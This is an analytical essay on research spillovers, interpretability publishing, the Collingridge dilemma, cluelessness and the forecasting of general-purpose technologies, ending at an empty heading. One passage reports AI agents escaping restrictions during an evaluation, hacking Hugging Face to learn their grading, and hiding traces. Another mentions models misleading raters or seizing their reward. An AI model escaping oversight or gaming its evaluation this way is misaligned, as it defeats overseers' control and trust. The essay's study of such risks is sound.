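Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his early RLHF work at OpenAI against the charge that it made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. In general, he expects safety research to contribute only a small part of capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, while many others are. He accepts that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

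His main positive argument is that simple methods have to work before anyone can study harder problems productively. Researchers can speculate that a model will learn to mislead the people who rate it, but they will find out more by building such a model and observing it. It is also hard to interest people in a hypothetical flaw in a method that nobody has made work. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components as the simple methods.

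Critics can reply that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop a method as simple as RLHF. Christiano finds a version of this the most compelling objection. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF worked poorly with the language models of the time, which made developing it early less valuable, and safety researchers could have spent those years on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected the follow-up methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

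Another critic worries about experiments that produce dangerous behaviour on purpose. Suppose researchers reward an AI agent for exploring its surroundings, and it eventually learns enough to seize control of its own reward. The researchers have demonstrated a danger, but they may also have shown other developers that rewarding exploration works. Christiano thinks that such experiments mainly need a weak system with a motive to betray its overseers, and that building one does not require new capabilities.

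Christiano also argues that putting ideas into practice builds skills that later safety methods will need, even if those methods look nothing like RLHF. A community that avoided anything commercially useful might end up doing no engineering. This is a fair criticism of a blanket refusal, which Hendrycks and Mazeika don't propose. They want safety and capability researchers to collaborate, and anomaly detection and adversarial training both involve plenty of engineering. Narrow projects may not provide experience with training the largest models, however. Gaining that experience also has a downside, since Christiano considers the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models a stronger ground for criticism than RLHF itself.

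Finally, withheld progress may arrive later in a sudden jump. If nobody makes AI models useful, people will underestimate them for longer, then catch up quickly when they realise their mistake. Slower growth in spending now also leaves more room for rapid growth later. Christiano would much rather a world-changing AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for spending to jump. He compares holding back useful AI to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that the pain will turn the public against new taxes.

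Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed in the comments that others were bound to do the same work. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training, and it employed many of the same people. Researchers had also told him that their work on RLHF made a difference and might not otherwise happen, so they could hardly excuse its harms as inevitable. Even if others would have done the work eventually, doing it sooner can matter. An early commercial success may bring less careful companies into the race, as Habryka feared, and they may not leave once everyone has caught up. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to arrive sooner or later, and that the benefit was starting on the next problem earlier. His answer is consistent, but it means that the benefit and the harm both come from the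 same speed-up, so both were small if the speed-up was short.

Christiano also complained that his critics credit so many separate causes with large effects on AI investment that the effects add up to far more than the total. Another commenter pointed out that such estimates can be legitimate. If two people start a company and neither would have done it alone, the whole company depended on each of them. So a large estimate for RLHF isn't wrong just because someone could make equally large estimates for other causes, although nobody should add them together.

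### Whether to publish interpretability findings

The same disagreement arises over interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Understanding a model better may help researchers find hidden dangers in it and also see how to make it more capable. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collects opinions on whether to share such findings.

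One argument for publishing interpretability research is that far more people work on making AI capable than on understanding it, so a new finding should make a bigger difference to the smaller field. Publication can also attract academics who would otherwise do capability research. Interpretability also needs good software, which improves when thousands of people use it and report problems. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models fairly easily.

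Opponents argue that nobody can separate the safe insights from the dangerous ones. One commenter called AI research "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into branches for reactors and bombs. On this view, an interpretability tool too weak to improve models is also too weak to help much with alignment. James Payor, another commenter, thought that published research on how language models work had already inspired attempts to design better ones.

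Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few capability gains that depended on interpreting particular networks. Most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error. But they suspected that interpretability would become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety, in which case the scarcity of such gains may only have reflected how undeveloped the field was. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a researcher who has published five minor findings without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

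They recommend showing findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of caution about AI, would go further if he could, creating a large community that shared its research internally, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposes that much secrecy because the field is still bad at a crucial task and needs to grow. He cares more about which projects researchers choose, and thinks that if publishing a finding would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

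The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on a Stanford University website, counts better models in favour of interpretability research. It cites the study of attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another), which has led to numerous fundamental improvements. It calls for researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. An opponent of open publication could cite the same improvements as spillovers. The improvements also make it harder to argue that interpretability research is too weak to have spillovers.

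In a 2025 essay, Amodei described other benefits of interpretability. It can make AI easier to use where the law requires an explanation for each decision, and it can help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. These benefits give people more reason to use AI and pay for its development, but a test of general capability would not measure them because neither makes the model itself more intelligent.

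### Where the views part

Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as safety work. He wants researchers to show that a project addresses an important failure, which is close to what the questionnaire requires. He and his critics disagree about how large the spillovers are and whether time gained early is worth more than time lost later.

A simple calculation shows how these two questions are connected. Suppose safety researchers withhold a useful method, and this delays AI progress by *d* weeks. Companies later catch up and recover a fraction *r* of the delay. Suppose also that a week of safety research achieves *k* times as much near the end, when researchers can study systems that are almost dangerous, as it does now. Withholding the method adds *d* early weeks and removes *r* × *d* late ones. Measured in early weeks, the net gain in safety research is:

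*d* × (1 − *k* × *r*)

For example, suppose the delay is 10 weeks and late weeks are worth three times as much as early ones. If companies recover a fifth of the delay, withholding the method gains the equivalent of 4 weeks of research. If they recover half, withholding it loses the equivalent of 5 weeks, even though the danger arrives 5 weeks later than it otherwise would.

Christiano believes that most effective safety work will happen close to the danger, and that catching up would cancel most of the benefit of delay. In his view, *k* × *r* is a little below 1, so even a large spillover does little harm. Someone who thinks that lost time mostly stays lost would put *r* close to zero and count every week of spillover almost in full. Nobody has measured *r*. Spending can grow quickly from a low base, as Christiano says, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, which limits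 how fast companies can catch up.

The calculation leaves out any new companies that an early success attracts and the safety benefit of the method itself, which may outweigh a small loss of time. But it suggests that the case for accepting spillovers weakens as dangerous AI gets closer. Christiano was defending work from 2017 to 2020, when a lost week was an early one. Once researchers are working with nearly dangerous systems, *k* is about 1, and a delay extends the most valuable period for safety research unless companies later make up the whole delay.

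## The case for correcting course instead of predicting

Funders have to judge effects in advance when they choose which technologies to develop first, and so do researchers when they weigh a spillover against a gain in safety. Some writers doubt that anyone can do this reliably for a technology with many uses. They would rather focus on noticing mistakes early and keeping them easy to correct.

### Von Neumann on intertwined technologies

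The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He thought new technologies had begun to affect the whole earth at once, so nations could no longer absorb the disruption by expanding into more space. He expected the obvious remedy, holding back the most dangerous technologies, to fail.

Von Neumann's main reason was that the parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, depend on one another so closely that stopping the harmful parts would, in the long run, mean stopping all technical progress. For example, anyone who learned enough about the atmosphere to improve the climate would also have learned how to use the climate as a weapon. Governments had tried to separate secret military research from open research, and had succeeded for perhaps five years. He guessed that a division of technology into useful and harmful subjects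 would disappear within ten years.

He also argued that a ban on a militarily useful technology would have to be worldwide, because countries would gain an advantage by breaking it. But an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to do it. His alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political institutions to help people make them. He thought most first guesses about the social effects of a technology were wrong. Some of his own guesses were also wrong, including his expectation that within a few decades energy might be free and people would be controlling the climate.

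Von Neumann's argument works better against a permanent separation of good and bad technology than against a temporary lead. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that a lead of several years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society, and von Neumann seems to have thought such a lead possible. He had already accepted that a few years could matter for a military secret, but thought that a dangerous technology would have to stay separate for good. As with a speed-up, the value of a delay depends on how soon a defence arrives, so a few years may be enough if one is close.

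### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the best-known obstacle to steering technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

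Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. These harms are now obvious, but they are hard to remove.

More careful study at the start would not fully solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs are still changing, and that many effects become visible only after companies have built the technology into products, sold it widely and made it part of economic life. Meanwhile, other technologies come to depend on it. A city giving up cars would also have to change its roads, shops and housing.

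Collingridge identified other reasons why change becomes difficult. Competing firms may all try to improve the same design instead of looking for a different one. Experts tend to be too optimistic about a technology when the organisations that promote it pay for their work. A forecast can also help to entrench the technology it concerns. If electricity planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the planners appear to have been right.

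### Choices that are cheap to reverse

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better were doomed, but that people could still control technology. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then undo its effects at little expense. He was suspicious of technologies with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

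Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose one large power station costs £1,000 million, and ten small ones with the same total output cost £1,200 million. If demand is half what the planners expected, a company that chose small stations can stop after five, having spent £600 million. The small stations therefore cost £200 million more if the forecast is right and £400 million less if demand is half the forecast. On average they are cheaper if the chance of that shortfall is above one in three.

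Croy objects that a calculation like this needs the kind of forecast Collingridge had given up on. Deciding how much flexibility to pay for requires some idea of how likely mistakes are and how much they will cost. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated even the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from its design, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Even if that is true, one can't tell from the design whether the flexibility is worth the expense.

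Croy therefore makes the more modest recommendation that, while knowledge is scarce, developers pursue several different options and make sure some of them are easy to correct. He also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of the first cars. His objection shows that Collingridge's approach still needs some prediction. But the power company in the example needs only one rough probability, not a list of everything that might go wrong.

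Collingridge's warning signs suit large engineering projects better than software. A computer program has no long lead time and needs no special buildings, yet it can be impossible to withdraw. If a company publishes the full parameters of an AI model, other people can keep copies even if the company later withdraws it. A company that offers the model only through its own servers can change or remove it, although by then thousands of firms may have built products on it.

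### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to safety policy. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means trying to avoid a danger before it does any harm, for instance by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to recover from them. His example of resilience is an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases.

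*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews the book in which Wildavsky developed the argument. Wildavsky thought the same objects and actions produce both safety and harm, so a ban that prevents some injuries also gives up any protection the banned thing would have provided. He added that a society that prevents all small failures never learns to handle new dangers. He preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, precautions may do more harm than good and use up money that could have improved health in other ways.

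Resilience is particularly useful against the indirect effects of a general-purpose technology because it lowers the risk from every hazard, including those that nobody has listed. In the longer version of the risk formula, it does this by raising people's ability to cope. For example, a hospital with spare beds can treat the victims of an accident that no planner foresaw.

Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky inferred from the long rise in public safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that governments contributed to the rise by monitoring public health, which is partly anticipation, so the trend does not show which strategy was responsible. He also objects that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but pays little attention to who receives them. Trial and error is less attractive to people who live beside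 a factory, because they are harmed by errors that others make.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend a related position, which they call "AI as normal technology". *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to recent cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' restrictions. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

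Kapoor and Narayanan want people to identify the specific dangers of such an escape and build defences against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent, because agents can carry them out without human help, and they also want defences against biological and military risks. They disagree with the many AI safety researchers who treat an escape as catastrophic in itself, on the assumption that an uncontrolled agent creates endless dangers.

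They expect additional money to achieve more in AI control, which restricts and monitors what agents can do, than in alignment. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that developers will need better ones as agents become more capable. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

Correcting course can include acting before accidents happen. Kapoor and Narayanan call for urgent action on cybersecurity while admitting that they don't know whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. But they rely on a forecast of their own, the "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while AI systems are still too weak to do serious damage, which gives people time to respond. They argue that the recent incidents support it, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they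 had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

The incidents fit the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence about more capable systems. Agents that hid their traces well would also be missing from the record. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Both mistakes matter for their approach because correction works only if institutions act on warnings and have enough time to do so.

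### Small trials and regulatory sandboxes

A small trial can reveal some harms before a technology becomes hard to change. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews mentions a computer system for entering doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced, because it did not perform as expected in real use. Hospitals count deaths, so they can detect this sort of higher-order effect early and repair or remove the system. Andrews recommends combining foresight with early testing. It is often realistic to aim to catch a harm before a technology spreads widely, even if nobody could have caught it before the first use.

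A regulatory sandbox is a legal framework for such trials. The regulator lets a company test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale, and watches the results closely. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes in member states.

A simple rule shows what the regulator hopes to learn. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the loss from approving a harmful product and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking the product is the better choice if:

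*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If *H* and *B* are equal, the regulator should block the product when harm is more likely than not. If *H* is nine times as large as *B*, the regulator should block it when the probability of harm is above 10%. The sandbox keeps the possible loss small during the trial and helps the regulator estimate *H*, *B* and the probability of harm.

This can work well for a program that decides who gets a bank loan, because the bank can count the bad loans and check how many reliable customers the program rejected. A general-purpose AI model is much harder to assess. Most of its benefits and harms will come from uses that other people invent after the trial, so the regulator cannot identify the losses from either mistake or assign definite values to *H* and *B*. A trial of the model as a tax adviser reveals little about what it would do for someone planning a cyberattack.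 Sandboxes are therefore better suited to particular applications than to the general-purpose models underlying them.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers are much more doubtful about prediction. In 2000 James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of their actions. He meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. But anyone who thinks consequences matter at all has some reason to worry about his argument.

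Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) illustrates the problem with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them get home slightly later and delay other people on the way. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will probably change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of the help.

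Greaves shows that these unforeseen effects probably don't cancel out completely. Suppose each effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, independently of the others. With *n* effects, the average size of the total, ignoring whether it is good or bad, is about 0.8 × √*n*, or 8 units for 100 effects and 80 for 10,000. This total is likely to be much larger than the benefit of crossing the road safely.

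Greaves still thinks this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out when we calculate the expected value of helping, and we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit.

Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. It gives a book of unknown colour a one-half chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if every colour is a separate option. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true, because it is plainly reasonable to give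 an unknown coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Medical statisticians make similar assumptions when they interpret trials.

"Complex" cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad indirect effects and no clear way to weigh them, is harder to dismiss. Greaves's example is a charity that gives away bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably also increases the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population being good. These arguments differ in kind, so it would be arbitrary to assume that they balance.

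A protective technology with known routes to harm is a case of complex cluelessness. When a vaccine laboratory publishes a method that could also help someone make a weapon, that risk isn't cancelled by an equally plausible story in which keeping the method secret helps someone make the weapon. Suppose publication brings 1 unit of benefit, a disaster would do 50 units of harm, and reasonable experts put the chance that publication causes a disaster anywhere between 1% and 5%. The expected value of publishing then ranges from +0.5 to −1.5. It is positive only if the chance is below 2%, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

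Uses of a general-purpose technology that nobody has thought of count neither for nor against it if there is no reason to expect them to be mainly good or mainly bad. They are then like the chance effects of helping the old lady. Anyone who cites such uses as a reason to oppose or support the technology needs some evidence of whether they tend to be harmful or beneficial.

Greaves considers several responses to complex cluelessness. The orthodox one is to act on a best estimate. If the laboratory's best estimate is 1.5%, it should publish, though another careful laboratory might choose 3% and keep the method secret. Alternatively, people can keep the whole range of probabilities. A permissive rule allows an action unless a single alternative is better on every estimate in the range, so the laboratory may either publish or not. A strict rule forbids an action if any alternative is better on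 even one estimate, so both choices are wrong. Greaves finds a third rule more promising, under which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permitted. This rule fits the laboratory's discomfort but gives it little help in deciding whether to publish.

She also notes that ordinary decisions, such as choosing a career or raising taxes, have the same structure, yet few people are paralysed by them. Perhaps people worry too much about cluelessness in philanthropy, or perhaps her account misses what is special about that case. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

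Staying flexible has remote consequences too, so cluelessness alone does not favour correction over prediction. Flexibility is useful if people can learn something relevant before they have to commit. The vaccine laboratory could wait while other experts study how much its method would help a weapon maker. If they reduce the upper estimate from 5% to 1.5%, publication has a positive expected value throughout the range, although no such study could settle what will happen a century later.

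### Harms that people cannot correct

The most serious objection to relying on correction is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose engineers fix a fault only after it has caused three failures, and each failure independently has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The risk of disaster before the fix is then about 3%. If the chance is 30% per failure, the risk is about 66%. Trial and error works well when early failures are mild, which is why the continuity hypothesis is so important to Kapoor and Narayanan.

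Clancy shows how much the possibility of extinction can affect whether speeding up science is worthwhile. He compares the past benefits of science with the danger that faster science will help people engineer deadly viruses. If civilisation is certain to survive, the benefits are larger as long as the new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, and the best forecasts are well below that. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on whose forecasts one trusts. In a large forecasting tournament, specialists' estimates of yearly extinction risk worked out at 140 times those of "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. With the specialists' figures, one version of Clancy's model implies that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy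 leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold.

Harm that isn't catastrophic can also become very hard to correct. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who wants more control over technologies during development because regulation is less effective once they are deeply entrenched. A general-purpose technology may become essential to many industries before its harm is clear in any of them. Governments eventually phased out the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but those had a narrower range of uses and manufacturers could replace them.

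Defenders of correcting course can answer that it rarely requires withdrawing a whole technology. Countries removed lead from petrol without giving up cars. Correcting one use at a time is much easier than abandoning a general-purpose technology, although the correction may come decades late and cannot undo earlier harm.

Most advocates of correcting course accept an exception for catastrophes. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky also agreed in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's call for defences against biological risks fits the same pattern. This exception requires only enough foresight to recognise that society might not recover from a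 certain kind of accident. A government can recognise this danger in an engineered pandemic even if it doesn't know which discovery would make one possible.

Wildavsky would add that prevention can cause irreversible harm too. If a government bans a line of research that would have produced a cure, lifting the ban later won't bring back the people who died without it. So irreversibility alone does not show that caution is safer, and someone still has to estimate how much harm each choice could cause.

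Both strategies still have trouble with unrecoverable harms that nobody has foreseen. Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that people cannot take in small steps. For a general-purpose technology, this would mean spreading it slowly enough that harms appear while few people depend on it. His followers might then support delays much like those that advocates of differential technology development want, even though they distrust the forecasts used to justify those delays. Genus and Stirling point out that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which need large and urgent changes. Small steps may add up to a large change, but Genus and Stirling do not think this fully resolves the conflict.

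## Why the uses of a general-purpose technology are hard to foresee

Whether to predict effects or correct mistakes depends partly on how good the predictions are. According to economists, predictions about general-purpose technologies are often poor because each invention changes what is worth inventing next, including in other industries.

### How one invention makes others worthwhile

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled this process in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*. The model has one general technology, such as the microchip, and many sectors that could use it. Better chips make research in those sectors more profitable, because they allow better products, such as hearing aids and machine tools. The sectors therefore invent more, which increases the demand for chips and makes it profitable to improve them again.

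David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, quote the example of the electric motor, which saved energy but also allowed engineers to design more efficient factories. A technology can also have effects far removed from its original purpose. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), which maps the development of AI, describes how cheap microchips led to video games, which spurred the development of graphics processors. People in other sectors now use those processors to handle large amounts of information in parallel, and most modern AI runs on them. An analyst in the early 1970s would have had to foresee the games industry to predict what chips would do for AI.

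The feedback between the general technology and its users makes forecasts very sensitive to omissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten sectors use a technology. Whenever it improves by 1%, each sector improves its own products by 0.2%. Whenever one sector's products improve by 1%, the makers of the general technology find it worth improving by another 0.3%. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. With *n* sectors and responses of *a* and *b*, the total is the initial improvement multiplied by:

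1 / (1 − *n* × *a* × *b*)

If the forecaster overlooked two sectors and there are really 12, the total is about 36%. If there are 15, it is 100%, so a forecaster who misses a third of the sectors gets a quarter of the true total. In reality, research becomes harder as the easy improvements run out, which would weaken the feedback. To account for this, the forecaster would have to know how quickly it happens in each sector, including those that don't exist yet.

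### What the first inventor could have known

In his 2010 paper, Bresnahan looks at the same process from the first inventor's position. People usually know their own business well, including what they could make and what it would cost, but they know much less about what people in other industries need or could invent. He calls this second kind of knowledge "entrepreneurial" and argues that it is scarce because a market economy spreads technical knowledge among so many firms.

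He adds it to the usual calculation of whether an invention will pay:

Expected profit = *V* × *λ* × *K* − *r*

Here *V* is the value that the invention would create, *λ* is the share that the inventor would keep, *K* is the probability the inventor gives to that value being realised, and *r* is the cost of the research. For example, suppose a chip would be worth £100 million if combined with a medical scanner that nobody has built. The chip maker would keep 40% of the value, and the research would cost £10 million. If the chip maker sees a 10% chance that someone will build the scanner, it expects to lose £6 million. Once the scanner is on sale, the chip maker might see an 80% chance that the combination will work, and it would then expect a profit of £22 million. The chip and the scanner are the same in both cases, so the difference in expected profit comes only from what the chip maker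 knows.

A meeting between the two companies would not necessarily have helped. Bresnahan points out that the people with the relevant knowledge may not know of each other. Even if they meet and speak frankly, a product that needs two inventions that don't yet exist may be too hypothetical to discuss usefully. He finds few cases in the history of office automation in which someone planned a general technology with its later applications in mind.

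When a regulator asks the maker of a new technology for a list of its uses, the maker may honestly not know. The problem is worst at the beginning. Once the first product goes on sale, other inventors can examine it and the maker can see who buys it, so both can better guess what comes next. Regulators therefore have some reason to watch the first applications closely, even though the Collingridge dilemma means the technology is already becoming harder to change by then.

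### Doubts about the category

Some historians doubt that general-purpose technologies are a distinct group. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that a single-purpose invention like the cotton gin could have large effects on productivity, while the felt-tip pen is general-purpose but only a marginal improvement on earlier pens. In *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017) reply that the felt-tip pen doesn't qualify because it has many close substitutes. If felt-tip pens disappeared, people would use other pens, but most modern equipment could not run without electricity. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, as with many categories in economics.

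Scholars also disagree about how many technologies qualify. Some recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, while others include lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that the concept may be "getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

The same disagreement arose over AI. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about large language models, argued that it was too early to put them in the same class as the printing press, partly because they might work badly in smaller languages and unfamiliar settings. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concluded that AI meets all three of the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology, and that its indirect effects may be much larger than its immediate productivity gains.

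The dispute over definitions matters here because people often recognise a general-purpose technology only in retrospect. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no obvious date in between when it became one. If people call an invention general-purpose because they found unexpected uses for it, a list of such technologies will leave out inventions that did only what their makers intended. People who judge from the history of these technologies will therefore probably overestimate how often a new invention will surprise them.

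Bekar and colleagues add that a technology's potential to become general-purpose is sometimes obvious early. Observers could tell that biotechnology had this potential, whereas the computer and the internet were surprises. A technology that looks promising early may also fail to spread. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use.

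### How combinations multiply

Counting the ways technologies could combine also illustrates the difficulty. With *n* technologies, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Technologies | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

An analyst who spent one minute on each pair of 20 technologies would finish in just over three hours. Checking every combination of any size would take nearly nine years of full-time work, and adding one more technology would double that time. Bresnahan summarises a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which the number of possible inventions grows explosively like this, until the cost of searching through them limits economic growth.

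The number of possible combinations greatly overstates the difficulty, however, because most combinations have no use. A laser, a plough and a vaccine have no joint use that anyone would pay for. Many larger combinations are just a useful pair with irrelevant additions. If one combination in 10,000 matters, 20 technologies produce about 105 that do, which is a manageable number for anyone who knows which ones to examine.

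Inventors usually start with technologies that already seem related to their problem, and experts in the field can often anticipate what they will find. Bresnahan cites research by Lee Fleming that contrasts this local search with more distant exploration, which may turn up combinations nobody had foreseen. An analyst who can't check everything might therefore do better to ask specialists from unrelated fields than more specialists from the same one.

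But the count is complete only if the analyst has listed every technology and each stays as it is. In many of the best-known failures of foresight, people did not anticipate a later improvement or partner technology.

### Electricity in factories

Electricity took about four decades to transform manufacturing. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Pethokoukis (2023) reports these figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, citing a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Steam supplied about 80% of factories' mechanical power around 1900 (Devine, 1983). By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%.

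At first, factory owners used electric motors much as they had used steam engines. One motor turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to a group of machines. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could build lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole factory.

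David thought these advantages were clear enough in principle. Adoption was delayed mainly because existing factories still worked and were not worth replacing. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places. The case is therefore good evidence that the timing of adoption is hard to predict, but weak evidence that nobody can foresee the uses of a new technology.

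The size of the effect was even harder to predict. David and Wright report that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. They attribute this partly to electricity and partly to a shortage of labour. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to reorganise their factories. Even an engineer who understood motors perfectly could not have predicted the size of the effect in 1900 without foreseeing the First World War and the immigration laws of the 1920s.

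Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and is one of Sandberg's conditions for useful foresight. Software can spread faster than electric motors because its users seldom have to put up new buildings, although they may still need years to reorganise their work around it.

### Lasers, computers and radio

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, collected examples in which well-informed people misjudged an invention that already worked.

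| Invention | What informed people expected | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Private messages between two points, such as a ship and the shore | Broadcasting to the public |
| Gas turbine for aircraft (1940) | An engine weighing 15 pounds per horsepower, too heavy to fly | A British engine weighing 0.4 pounds per horsepower, running within a year |
| Transistor (1947) | Better hearing aids | Nearly all later electronics |
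| Computer (1949) | A few machines for science and data processing | Machines that were much smaller, cheaper and more reliable |
| Laser | Nothing of use to a telephone company | Telephone calls through optical fibre |

The prediction about computers by Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, was reasonable for the computers of the time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes, was more than 100 feet long and was bound to be unreliable, so few customers would have wanted one. But Watson failed to foresee how much engineers would improve computers. The committee that rejected the gas turbine made a similar mistake and was wrong about the turbine's weight by a factor of nearly 40.

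Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never been important in communications. A laser alone was indeed of little use for telephone calls, but it became useful when engineers could send its light along thin glass fibres. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at a time. The first fibre-optic cable, installed in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. To foresee the laser's value, the lawyers would have needed to understand a second technology and how to combine the two.

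Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" describes such cases better than "uncertainty", because decision-makers lacked even a rough idea of how likely different outcomes were. He doubts that people will become much better at predicting the uses of new technologies. He would rather look for incentives and institutions that help them discover those uses sooner, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he deliberately chose some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. His collection therefore leaves out experts who were pessimistic about inventions that went on to fail, as well as those who were too optimistic. His cases show that well-placed people can be badly wrong about a working invention, but not how often this happens.

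### Unexpected uses and unexpected harms

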